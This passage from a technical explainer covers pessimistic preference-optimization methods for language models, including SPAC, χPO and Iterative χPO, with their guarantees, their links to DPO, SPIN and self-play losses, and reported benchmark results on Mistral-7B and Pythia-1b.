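Take one prompt and a baseline response R that always serves as the comparison. Response A beat R in 280 of 400 comparisons. Response B beat R in three of four, although only 40% of people actually prefer it. The maximum-likelihood reward ranks B first. Now let $\lambda = \sqrt{n} \approx 20$, and let the policy give A and B with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$. Setting the derivatives of the critic's loss to zero gives the win rates against R that the critic predicts:

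$$\text{A}:\ \frac{280 - 20\,p_A}{400}, \qquad\qquad \text{B}:\ \frac{3 - 20\,p_B}{4}.$$

If the policy always answers A, the critic can lower A's predicted win rate only from 70% to 65%, because it has to fit 400 comparisons. If the policy always answers B, four comparisons are too few to offset the downward pressure on B's score. The formula gives a negative value, so the score drops to the lowest the critic is allowed to give. If the policy never answers B, the critic leaves B at 75%, which is far too high but harmless. The predictions for A and B are equal, at 65%, when $p_B$ is about 2%, so the average policy settles at answering A 98% of the time.

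### One loss for both players

In this form the algorithm needs a reward model alongside the policy, and the mirror-descent step needs a sum over every possible text. Ji and colleagues remove both problems with the change of variables behind DPO. Taking logarithms in the policy update gives

$$f_t(x,y) = \eta\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} + \eta\log Z_t(x),$$

where $Z_t(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. It depends only on the prompt. The advantage and the preference loss both contain only differences between scores for the same prompt, so $Z_t$ cancels and nobody has to compute it.

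Choosing a critic is therefore the same as choosing the next policy. Write $f_\pi = \eta\log(\pi/\pi_t)$ for the critic that corresponds to a candidate policy $\pi$. Substituting it into the critic's objective merges the two steps:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\min_\pi\ \Big\{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n \big[f_\pi(x_j,y_j) - f_\pi(x_j,y_j')\big] + \lambda\,\mathcal E(f_\pi)\Big\}.$$

Here $y_j$ is the response sampled from $\pi_t$, and $y_j'$ is the dataset response paired with it. The first sum makes the model's own responses less likely relative to those in the dataset. The preference loss $\mathcal E(f_\pi)$ makes chosen responses more likely relative to rejected ones.

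Training the model against its own output implements the critic's pessimism. A response keeps its probability only if lowering it would make the annotators' choices harder to explain. A response freshly sampled from a language model almost never occurs in the dataset, so no comparison directly keeps its probability from being lowered. Generalization does so indirectly, because the network uses the same weights for similar responses. If annotators liked those, lowering the new response's probability raises the preference loss.

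In each round, SPAC generates one response per prompt and then trains on three per prompt, compared with two for DPO. The current policy serves as the frozen reference, so memory use is close to DPO's. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes the repeated generation as SPAC's main disadvantage compared with DPO. The generation requires no new human labels, so SPAC is still offline.

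### DPO and SPIN as limiting cases

Divide the merged loss by $\lambda$ and let $\lambda$ grow without bound. The first sum disappears, and a single round minimizes

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log\sigma\left(\eta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+ \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+ \mid x_i)} - \eta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^- \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^- \mid x_i)}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. This is exactly the DPO loss, with $\eta$ as its regularization weight. Only the best-fitting reward counts as plausible in this limit, so no pessimism remains.

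At $\lambda = 0$ the preference loss disappears instead. If the dataset response $y_j'$ is always the chosen one, the remaining objective is a version of SPIN, a 2024 method by Chen and colleagues that needs no preference labels. SPIN trains a model to distinguish expert responses from its own, and stops improving once the two are indistinguishable. Without the preference loss, SPAC treats every reward function as plausible, so a policy must imitate the dataset responses to ensure that no critic can rate it below them.

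The match is exact only for a linear form of SPIN, because the original applies a log-sigmoid to the difference of log-ratios. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse both forms in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*. Linear SPIN minimizes the total variation distance between the model and the expert, provided the rewards stay within fixed bounds. Li, Zhang and colleagues point out that a log-ratio of two policies has no such bounds.

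SPAC's merged loss has the same problem. The first sum goes to minus infinity as the probability of a sampled response goes to zero. The preference loss prevents this only if the network can't lower that probability without also changing the probabilities of the responses that annotators compared. A positive $\lambda$ therefore doesn't guarantee that the loss has a minimum.

### Why the critic cannot represent a cycle

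The implicit critic $\eta\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_t(y \mid x))$ scores one response at a time. It predicts that $y$ beats $y'$ with log-odds $f(y) - f(y')$, and around any three responses these log-odds cancel:

$$[f(y_1) - f(y_2)] + [f(y_2) - f(y_3)] + [f(y_3) - f(y_1)] = 0.$$

In the three-annotator cycle of Munos and colleagues, each winner has odds of two to one, so the true log-odds around the cycle add up to $3\log 2 \approx 2.08$. No choice of network weights can reproduce this sum, and pessimism doesn't help, because every critic in the plausible range also fails to reproduce it.

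More data doesn't help either. In the theory, $\lambda$ grows with the dataset, so the critic approaches the best-fitting reward. With the unequal sampling of the earlier example, the policy then approaches always answering $y_3$, and SPAC has no opponent that could answer $y_2$ and expose the weakness. PRPO, a later method, keeps the adversary but has it score pairs of responses.

### The guarantee and what it requires

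The Bradley–Terry assumption greatly weakens the coverage requirement, from unilateral coverage to single-policy coverage. It is enough to know how much better the best policy is than the data policy, and any other comparison follows by subtraction.

For a candidate reward $f$, let $e_f(y,y')$ be its error on a reward difference, that is, $r^\star(x,y) - r^\star(x,y')$ minus $f(x,y) - f(x,y')$. Ji and colleagues define the coverage constant

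$$C = \sup_f\ \frac{\big|\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi^\star,\,y'\sim\pi_{\text{data}}}[e_f(y,y')]\big|}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi_{\text{data}}}[e_f(y,y')^2]}},$$

where $\pi^\star$ is now the reward-maximizing policy. It measures how much an error of typical size on the data can grow when the target policy writes the response. The square of $C$ is at most the largest ratio of $\pi^\star$ to $\pi_{\text{data}}$, so if the best response makes up 1% of the data policy's output, $C$ is at most 10. It can be far smaller if the reward model generalizes well.

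The theorem also assumes that the critic comes from a finite class containing $r^\star$, with all scores between $-R$ and $R$. Write $L$ for the logarithm of the number of candidates divided by $\delta$, and $D$ for the KL divergence of $\pi^\star$ from the starting model. With suitable $\lambda$ and $\eta$, the returned mixture $\hat\pi$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb E_{\pi^\star}[r^\star] - \mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[r^\star]\ \lesssim\ C\kappa\sqrt{\frac{L}{n}} + R\sqrt{\frac{L}{n}} + R\sqrt{\frac{D}{T}}.$$

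The symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. The first two terms shrink with more comparisons and the last with more rounds. The factor $\kappa$ is one divided by the smallest slope of $\sigma$ on $[-R,R]$, and it converts errors in win probability into errors in reward. When one response almost always wins, even a large change in the reward gap barely changes the win rate, so comparisons give little information about the gap. Raising $R$ from 1 to 5 raises $\kappa$ from about 5 to 150, and keeping the first term the same size then takes about 870 times as much data. The true dependence on $R$ is steeper, because two scores in $[-R,R]$ can differ by up to $2R$, so the smallest slope should be taken over $[-2R,2R]$.

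The proof splits the loss of each round's policy into four terms:

$$A_{r^\star}(\pi^\star) - A_{r^\star}(\pi_t) = \underbrace{A_{r^\star}(\pi^\star) - A_{f_t}(\pi^\star)}_{\text{error on the target}} + \underbrace{A_{f_t}(\pi^\star) - A_{f_t}(\pi_t)}_{\text{regret}} + \underbrace{A_{f_t}(\pi_t)}_{\text{critic's estimate}} - \underbrace{A_{r^\star}(\pi_t)}_{\text{true advantage}}.$$

The regret is how much worse the policy does than $\pi^\star$ against the same critics. A standard analysis of mirror descent shows that the average regret per round is of order $R\sqrt{D/T}$.

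Coverage bounds the error on the target. If $\Delta = \mathcal E(f_t) - \mathcal E(r^\star)$ is the extra preference loss of the critic, the error is at most of order

$$C\kappa\sqrt{\Delta + \frac Ln}\ \le\ \frac{C^2\kappa^2}{4\lambda} + \lambda\Delta + \frac{\lambda L}{n}.$$

The term $\lambda\Delta$ could be large, since the critic is free to fit the data poorly. But the critic minimizes $A_f(\pi_t) + \lambda\mathcal E(f)$, and the true reward is one of its options, so

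$$A_{f_t}(\pi_t) - A_{r^\star}(\pi_t) + \lambda\Delta \ \le\ 0$$

up to sampling error, which supplies the term $R\sqrt{L/n}$. A critic that fits worse must therefore underrate the policy by enough to make up for it. What remains is $C^2\kappa^2/(4\lambda) + \lambda L/n$, which is smallest when $\lambda$ is proportional to $\sqrt n$ and then has the order of the theorem's first term. The published proof drops a factor of $\kappa^2$ from $\Delta$. Restoring it changes how $\lambda$ depends on $\kappa$ but leaves the bound intact.

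This argument does not assume that $\pi^\star$ is optimal, so the same bound holds for any other target policy, with its own $C$ and $D$. SPAC can therefore compete with a good policy that the data cover, even if they do not cover the best one.

### From the theorem to the training run

The algorithm that Ji and colleagues ran on a language model differs from the one they analysed, first in the size of $\lambda$. Each round of their experiment uses 20,000 comparisons, so the theory calls for a $\lambda$ of about 141 times the other factors, but they use 1.0 because large values make training unstable. In the example with A and B, $\lambda = 1$ would let the critic push even A to its lowest score. A thousand times more comparisons wouldn't help, because the preference loss is an average and its effect does not grow with $n$. Kang and Oh similarly point out that, in this kind of game, a likelihood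 penalty without a multiplier gives no guarantee of learning efficiently from data.

To make the small value workable, Ji and colleagues put the first part of the loss through a log-sigmoid as well. It becomes the average of $-\log\sigma(z_j)$, with

$$z_j = \frac\eta2\log\frac{\pi(y_j^+ \mid x_j)}{\pi_t(y_j^+ \mid x_j)} + \frac\eta2\log\frac{\pi(y_j^- \mid x_j)}{\pi_t(y_j^- \mid x_j)} - \eta\log\frac{\pi(y_j \mid x_j)}{\pi_t(y_j \mid x_j)}.$$

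This term can't fall below zero, which prevents the runaway behaviour of the linear version. It also averages over the chosen and rejected responses instead of using only the chosen one. This is closer to the theory because the proof requires $y_j'$ to be a typical draw from the data policy, and a chosen response is better than typical.

Ji and colleagues present the log-sigmoid as a way to keep the same level of regularization without a huge $\lambda$, but it does this only late in a round, if at all. The slope of $-\log\sigma(z)$ has size $1/(1+e^z)$, so the preference loss has a relative weight of $1+e^z$ when $\lambda = 1$. This weight is 2 at the start of a round, when the new policy equals the old one, and reaches 141 only at $z \approx 4.9$. With their $\eta = 0.1$, the dataset responses would by then have gained about 49 in log-probability relative to the sampled one. The critic also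 no longer minimizes the policy's average advantage, so the proof's central inequality doesn't apply.

Another gap between the theory and the experiments is the number of rounds. With the constants in the proof, the last term of the bound at $T = 3$ exceeds $2R$, the largest possible loss, when $D$ is above 1.5. If the starting model gives the best response 1% of the time, $D$ is 4.6. The guarantee also applies to a uniform mixture of all the rounds' policies, and using that mixture would require storing every version and picking one at random for each answer. Ji and colleagues instead evaluate each round's policy separately and report the last as their final result. They also divide the dataset into three parts, one per round, whereas the theoretical critic uses every comparison in every round.

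Tengyang Xie co-wrote both SPAC and *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, which lists SPAC among the algorithms that cannot feasibly be implemented in a way faithful to their theory. That paper instead obtains single-policy coverage by adding a χ² penalty to DPO.

### The 2024 test on Mistral-7B

Ji and colleagues started from a supervised fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Their training data, UltraFeedback Binarized, had about 60,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response that GPT-4 had judged. They trained for two epochs per round on four A100 GPUs. They evaluated the model on the six tasks of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which test knowledge, commonsense reasoning, truthfulness and grade-school mathematics.

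| | Starting model | DPO | SPIN, round 1 | SPIN, round 3 | SPAC, round 1 | SPAC, round 2 | SPAC, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 58.11 | 62.20 | 59.98 | 57.59 | 62.20 | 64.33 | 65.10 |
| HellaSwag | 82.15 | 84.65 | 82.48 | 81.72 | 83.57 | 84.46 | 85.09 |
| MMLU | 59.78 | 60.22 | 58.87 | 57.75 | 60.91 | 60.13 | 60.18 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.03 | 49.52 | 57.66 | 53.97 | 54.43 | 55.54 | 55.78 |
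| Winogrande | 77.90 | 79.08 | 78.14 | 77.51 | 78.53 | 80.11 | 79.79 |
| GSM8k | 39.65 | 36.01 | 38.97 | 34.87 | 38.67 | 41.55 | 40.86 |
| Average | 60.10 | 61.95 | 62.68 | 60.57 | 63.05 | 64.35 | 64.47 |

SPAC has the highest average, and it improves in every round, while SPIN gets worse after its first. Nearly half of SPAC's total gain over the starting model comes from TruthfulQA. Its lead over DPO comes mostly from TruthfulQA and GSM8k, a mathematics test on which DPO scores below the starting model. The training data, UltraFeedback, contains no mathematical reasoning problems, and Ji and colleagues suggest that pessimism reduces forgetting by limiting overfitting to that data.

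The experiment can't confirm that explanation, because DPO trained once against a fixed reference, while SPAC replaced its reference twice and generated new responses each time. A fair test of the critic would require running DPO for three rounds in the same way, or varying $\lambda$, and Ji and colleagues report neither. They used a single random seed for every run. They also didn't measure overoptimization, which would require tracking a learned reward alongside an independent measure of quality during training. Benchmark accuracy shows that the model kept its abilities, but it is weak evidence of whether people prefer its answers.

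### Later pessimistic methods with scalar rewards

Later work kept the scalar reward but applied pessimism differently. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) introduced POWER, which optimizes a policy under the least favourable reward with a weighted entropy term, and tested it on Llama-3-8B. Robust DPO, the pointwise method of Ahmed, Wang and Wang, can adjust a trained DPO model without retraining. In their small test on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the adjustment left preference accuracy unchanged at 58%.

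*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) separates the critic from the policy again. Its method, PET, lowers a reward model's scores for the best of 64 sampled responses while keeping the model's fit to the comparisons, then trains a policy on the adjusted reward. On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model, a policy trained without a KL penalty beat human summaries 40.8% of the time with the pessimistic reward and 7.2% with the ordinary one. The ordinary reward with a KL penalty reached 40.2%, so pessimism replaced the penalty without clearly improving on it. A later version, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, also reports that PET largely removes the reward model's bias toward long responses.

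Xu and colleagues criticize SPAC and other methods based on DPO for being too pessimistic, because the change of variables requires a KL penalty. The objection is weaker for SPAC than for DPO. SPAC penalizes distance from the previous round's policy, so the model can move far from its starting point over many rounds, though three rounds may be too few to show this. The theorem also compares the model with the best policy without any penalty. Neither Xu and colleagues nor *Sail into the Headwind* included SPAC in their main comparisons, so the 2024 experiment is the main evidence on how it performs.

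## Iterative χPO: pessimism inside a direct self-play loss

SPAC's critic scores one response at a time, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences. Iterative χPO handles general preferences and still needs only supervised training on a squared loss. Audrey Huang, Wenhao Zhan and colleagues introduced it in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They began with χPO, a small change to DPO that makes it pessimistic, then made the same change to a type of self-play loss that other researchers already use to train language models.

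### Self-play as regression on log-probabilities

Taking logarithms of the multiplicative-weights update gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} = \eta\,P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \log Z_t(x),$$

where $Z_t$ is the normalizing sum. A direct Nash-style loss trains the network to satisfy this equation on sampled responses. The main methods differ in how they handle $Z_t$ and the win rate, neither of which anyone can compute exactly for a language model.

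SPPO, the method of Wu and colleagues, estimates the win rate by sampling several responses from $\pi_t$ and comparing them with one another. It then minimizes the average of

$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\big[P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \tfrac12\big]\Big)^2.$$

The constant 1/2 replaces $\log Z_t/\eta$. This is exact at an unregularized Nash policy, because every response the policy gives wins against it half the time.

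INPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, works with pairs of responses, so $Z_t$ cancels. It also avoids estimating win rates. Without its KL penalty, the loss for a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, both sampled from $\pi_t$, is

$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big)^2.$$

The target $\eta/2$ is the same for every pair. A response that wins 70% of its comparisons is the winner in seven pairs out of ten and the loser in three, and the opposing updates from these pairs average out to the correct update. To include the KL penalty, INPO replaces $\log\pi_t$ with a weighted average of $\log\pi_t$ and $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

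Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization* (DNO), treat the step as classification. DNO divides the difference between the two log-ratios by $\eta$, converts it into a probability with $\sigma$, and fits this to $\sigma$ of the difference in win rates. Win rates differ by at most 1, so the target never exceeds about 0.73. Their experiments use a cruder version, in which an annotator rates several of the model's responses together with one from a stronger teacher, and the learner keeps only pairs with a large gap in rating and sets their target to 1. The loss then becomes the DPO loss with $\pi_t$ as the reference, which is why *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) describes practical DNO as an iterative version of DPO.

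None of these losses, even INPO's with its KL penalty, depends on how much evidence supports the learned preferences. Collecting new labels doesn't fully solve this problem. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li et al., 2026) constructs a game in which INPO labels new responses every round but still needs a number of comparisons exponential in $1/\tau$, because its policy rarely samples the responses that matter. At $\tau = 0.01$, the bound implies at least a 50% chance that INPO stays a constant distance from equilibrium through its first nine billion comparisons. Nan and colleagues therefore add a second policy to find informative opponents. An offline learner can't get labels for the responses such a policy finds, so it has to avoid relying on responses its data barely cover.

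### χPO: a different link function

DPO rests on the fact that the best policy under a KL penalty satisfies $r(x,y) = \tau\log z + Z(x)$, where $z = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the factor by which the policy has changed the response's probability. Huang and colleagues keep this derivation but add the χ² divergence to the penalty:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(z-1)^2\big].$$

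The sum of the two divergences is the average of $f(z) = \tfrac12(z-1)^2 + z\log z$ over responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Maximizing expected reward minus $\tau$ times this sum gives

$$r(x,y) = \tau\,\phi(z) + Z(x), \qquad \phi(z) = f'(z) = z + \log z.$$

The function $\phi$ is called the link function because it links rewards to probability ratios. χPO replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss with it and minimizes the average of

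$$-\log\sigma\big(\tau\phi(z^+) - \tau\phi(z^-)\big),$$

where $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the ratios for the chosen and rejected responses. The algorithm also clips the difference inside $\sigma$. The logarithm in $\phi$ is there for a technical reason. Under a χ² penalty alone, the best policy may give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the formula for $r$ then fails. Any positive weight on the KL part prevents this, and the guarantee holds even when that weight is tiny.

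For large $z$, $\phi$ grows roughly in proportion to $z$, while the logarithm grows much more slowly. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and $\tau = 0.1$, a KL penalty lets $\log z$ reach 10, so the policy can multiply a response's probability by up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Under the mixed penalty, the limit is about 8.8. The ratios average to one, so some response must have $z \le 1$ and therefore $\phi(z) \le \phi(1) = 1$. No other response's $\phi$ can be more than $1/\tau = 10$ higher, so $z + \log z \le 11$, which holds only for $z$ up to about 8.8.

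Suppose $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ produces a certain response once in 10,000 samples, so a small dataset probably doesn't contain it. Suppose also that the learned model wrongly assigns this response a payoff of 1 and every other response 0. At $\tau = 0.1$, the KL-regularized policy produces this response 69% of the time, while the policy with the mixed penalty produces it 0.09% of the time.

The limit applies to the probability of a whole response, so it is severe for long texts. In a 200-token response, a factor of 11 allows each token's probability to rise by only 1.2% on average, and a factor of 22,000 allows 5%.

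### Why the χ² penalty acts as pessimism

A penalty is pessimistic if it grows with the possible error in a policy's estimated value. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the mean squared error of the learned reward differences on pairs drawn from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and let $C_\pi$ be the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over responses from $\pi$. This coverage coefficient equals $1 + 2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the average error on responses from $\pi$ by

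$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C_\pi}\ \le\ \frac{\tau C_\pi}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\tau}\ =\ \tau D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \frac\tau2 + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\tau}.$$

The last two terms are the same for every policy. Up to that constant, the estimated value minus the χ² penalty is a lower bound on the true value, as pessimism requires.

The KL divergence, by contrast, grows more slowly than the error bound. If one policy always gives a response that has probability 1/100 under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and another always gives one that has probability 1/10,000, the second policy's error bound is ten times as wide, but its KL divergence is only twice as large.

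With Bradley–Terry preferences, this argument gives χPO a guarantee under single-policy coverage. The shortfall from any target policy $\pi^\star$ is of order $\sqrt{C_{\pi^\star}/n}$, times factors that depend on the size of the policy class and the range of the rewards. SPAC offers a similar guarantee but needs many rounds of training, while χPO needs one. Reaching this rate requires tuning $\tau$ to $C_{\pi^\star}$, which is unknown in advance. If $\tau$ is chosen without knowing $C_{\pi^\star}$, the bound scales with $C_{\pi^\star}$ instead of $\sqrt{C_{\pi^\star}}$.

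Huang and colleagues also construct an example in which DPO fails for every choice of $\tau$. If $\tau$ is small, DPO puts too much probability on a rare response whose learned reward is too high. Avoiding this requires $\tau$ to be at least about $1/(2\log n)$, but a penalty that strong prevents DPO from exploiting small but real differences in reward elsewhere. With a fixed positive probability, DPO's loss is at least of order $1/\log n$, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ for χPO. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million reduces $1/\log n$ by a third and $1/\sqrt n$ by a factor of ten. Several earlier methods that implement pessimism by adding an imitation term to the DPO objective fail on the same example.

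χPO still doesn't count comparisons. It treats a response's probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as a measure of how well the data cover it, so the argument needs $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to have produced the dataset. If another policy did, a small χ² divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ says little about the size of the error.

### An offline test on summarization

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of human comparisons between summaries. They trained Pythia-1b, a one-billion-parameter model, and used GPT-4o to judge how often its summaries beat a baseline. The win rates are percentages averaged over three random seeds.

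| $\tau$ | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

This test is fully offline, since both methods train on the same fixed comparisons and collect no new labels. χPO holds up far better when training is long or the penalty is weak. It still overoptimizes somewhat, as its win rate falls by eight points between the second and fourth epochs at $\tau = 0.05$. At their best settings, the difference between the two methods is within the noise.

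At the same $\tau$, χPO also has a stronger penalty than DPO, and its policies did stay closer to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Part of its advantage in each row may therefore come from the penalty's strength rather than its shape. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence would separate the two effects. Still, χPO is the safer choice for a practitioner who can't tune $\tau$ carefully.

### Two games that the data cannot distinguish

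The proof that single-policy coverage is not enough under general preferences uses four responses and two possible preference models. The data policy answers $y_1$ half the time and $y_2$ half the time. In both games $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ tie with one another, so the games differ only in how often each response beats $y_4$:

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against $y_4$, game 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
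| Win rate against $y_4$, game 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

Always answering $y_1$ is a Nash policy in game 1, and always answering $y_2$ is one in game 2. The data cover both policies well. But every comparison in the dataset is a tie between $y_1$ and $y_2$ (or between a response and itself), so a learner can't tell from any number of comparisons which of the two loses to $y_4$. Always answering $y_4$ doesn't avoid the problem, because $y_3$ beats it in game 1.

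A short calculation shows that mixing doesn't help enough. Count a certain win as 1 and a certain loss as −1, and let a policy give the four responses with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_4$. In game 1, an opponent who always answers $y_4$ earns $p_2 - p_3$, and one who always answers $y_3$ earns $p_4$. The better of these earns at least the average of the two. In game 2, an opponent who always answers $y_4$ earns $p_1 + p_3$. Adding the two games gives at least

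$$\frac{p_2 - p_3 + p_4}{2} + p_1 + p_3 = \frac{1 + p_1}{2} \ \ge\ \frac12.$$

The duality gap is twice what the best opponent earns, so the gaps in the two games add up to at least 1. The data are the same in both games, so an algorithm must behave the same way in both, and its expected gap is at least 1/2 in one of them. This is stronger than the published bound of 1/8.

### Iterative χPO, line by line

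Iterative χPO begins by fitting a preference model. It works with the payoff $\ell(x,y,y') = 2P(y \succ y' \mid x) - 1$, which runs from −1 to 1 and changes sign when the two responses swap places. From a class of functions with this symmetry, the learner picks

$$\hat\ell = \arg\min_{\ell}\ \sum_{i=1}^n \big(\ell(x_i, y_i^+, y_i^-) - 1\big)^2.$$

The fitted payoff reflects the win rate, even though every target is 1. If $y$ beat $y'$ in seven of ten comparisons, the three it lost enter with the sign of $\ell$ reversed, and the total squared error is smallest at $\ell = 0.4$, which corresponds to a win rate of 70%.

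The learner next draws $m$ prompts and samples two responses to each from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. These pairs need no labels, so generating them takes only computing time, and the learner reuses them in every round. The first policy is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

In round $t$, the current policy writes one response $b_t$ to each prompt. This is the opponent, and $\hat\ell$ scores both responses in the pair against it. The difference in their scores,

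$$s_t(y,y') = \hat\ell(x,y,b_t) - \hat\ell(x,y',b_t),$$

is a noisy estimate of how much better $y$ does than $y'$ against $\pi_t$. One opponent per prompt is enough because the noise averages out over rounds.

The new policy comes from a regression on these differences. Write

$$\Phi_\pi(y,y') = \tau\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right) - \tau\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)}\right)$$

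for the reward difference that a policy implies under the mixed penalty. The learner chooses $\pi_{t+1}$ to minimize

$$\sum_{(x,y,y')}\Big(\big(1+\tfrac1\eta\big)\Phi_\pi(y,y') - \tfrac1\eta\,\Phi_{\pi_t}(y,y') - s_t(y,y')\Big)^2,$$

after clipping the first two terms together to the range from −4 to 4. If the fit is perfect, rearranging gives

$$\Phi_{\pi_{t+1}} = \frac{\Phi_{\pi_t} + \eta\,s_t}{1+\eta}.$$

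Each round therefore takes a weighted average of the old implied rewards and the latest scores. With a logarithm in place of $\phi$, this is INPO's KL-regularized self-play update, up to a rescaling of the step size. Using $\phi$ as the link function keeps every policy's ratio to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ below about $1 + 2/\tau$, where 2 is the range of the payoffs.

After $T$ rounds, the algorithm returns a uniform mixture of all the policies. It never searches a plausible set or trains a separate opponent. Since the sampled pairs don't change, the learner can store most of the numbers used in each regression.

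Self-play works here because each player's penalty depends only on its own policy. This keeps the game symmetric, unlike the game with a least favourable preference model. However, the penalty keeps both the policy and its opponent close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The algorithm therefore limits overestimation of the policy's unfamiliar responses, but doesn't train the policy against a strong opponent who uses them.

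### The guarantee and its coverage condition

That weakness appears as a separate term in the guarantee. Let $\mathrm{excess}(C)$ be the amount by which the best opponent of $\hat\pi$ earns more than the best opponent whose χ² divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is at most $C$ on every prompt. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the duality gap of $\hat\pi$ is at most of order

$$\min_{C \ge 1}\left\{\mathrm{excess}(C) + C\left(\frac{\log(|\Pi||\mathcal L|/\delta)}{\sqrt n} + \frac{V\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\sqrt m}\right)\right\},$$

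where $|\Pi|$ and $|\mathcal L|$ count the candidate policies and payoff functions, and $V$ bounds the first two terms in the regression before clipping. The theorem assumes that the true payoff function is among the candidates, and that the policy class contains the exact update from any of its members.

The bound is small if some opponent close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does nearly as well against $\hat\pi$ as the best possible opponent. Huang and colleagues call this condition local coverage, and single-policy coverage doesn't imply it. In the two games above, every score difference is zero, so Iterative χPO never leaves the even mixture of $y_1$ and $y_2$. Opponents restricted to those two responses can only tie with this mixture, while $y_4$ beats it 75% of the time in either game.

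Unilateral coverage implies local coverage but is a much stronger condition. Suppose there are 1,000 responses, all equally likely under the data policy, and the Nash policy always gives the same one. The unilateral coefficient is a million, but no opponent's χ² divergence exceeds 500. If an opponent could use a response that the data policy never gives, unilateral coverage fails, while local coverage still holds if that response would lose to $\hat\pi$, because the best opponent then has no reason to choose it.

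Nobody can check local coverage in advance, because it depends on the true preferences and on the policy that training returns. The bound also grows in proportion to $C$, so reducing the gap to $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $C^2/\epsilon^2$ comparisons, although Huang and colleagues give $C/\epsilon^2$ in their discussion of the theorem.

Iterative χPO needs more computation than its simple loss suggests. With plenty of unlabelled pairs, the theorem sets $T$ close to $n$, so 10,000 comparisons require thousands of regressions. It also sets $\eta = 1/T$, and the regression multiplies the difference between two policies by $1/\eta$. $V$ must therefore be at least of order $T$ if the class contains a policy that differs substantially from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Making the last term as small as the one before it then takes on the order of $n^3$ unlabelled pairs, or a trillion for 10,000 comparisons.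 Restricting each regression to policies near the current one might remove this problem, but the theorem doesn't cover that variant.

Huang and colleagues analyse Iterative χPO only in theory. The summarization experiment tests χPO, which has no opponent and assumes Bradley–Terry preferences.

### Regularized self-play in practice

The closest experiment with a χ² penalty in self-play is in *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025). *RSPO* adds a penalty for diverging from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to the SPPO loss and compares several divergences. The main model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, is trained on about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts split across three rounds. In each round the model writes five responses per prompt, and PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter preference model, compares them.

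The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, which are adjusted so that longer responses gain no advantage. Self-BLEU measures the overlap among 16 responses to the same prompt, so a lower value means more varied responses.

| Penalty toward $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Self-BLEU, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 24.79 | 26.89 | 28.53 | 0.758 |
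| χ² | 26.70 | 28.78 | 29.97 | 0.739 |
| KL | 25.52 | 32.26 | 34.21 | 0.691 |
| KL in both directions | 23.16 | 27.91 | 35.44 | 0.714 |

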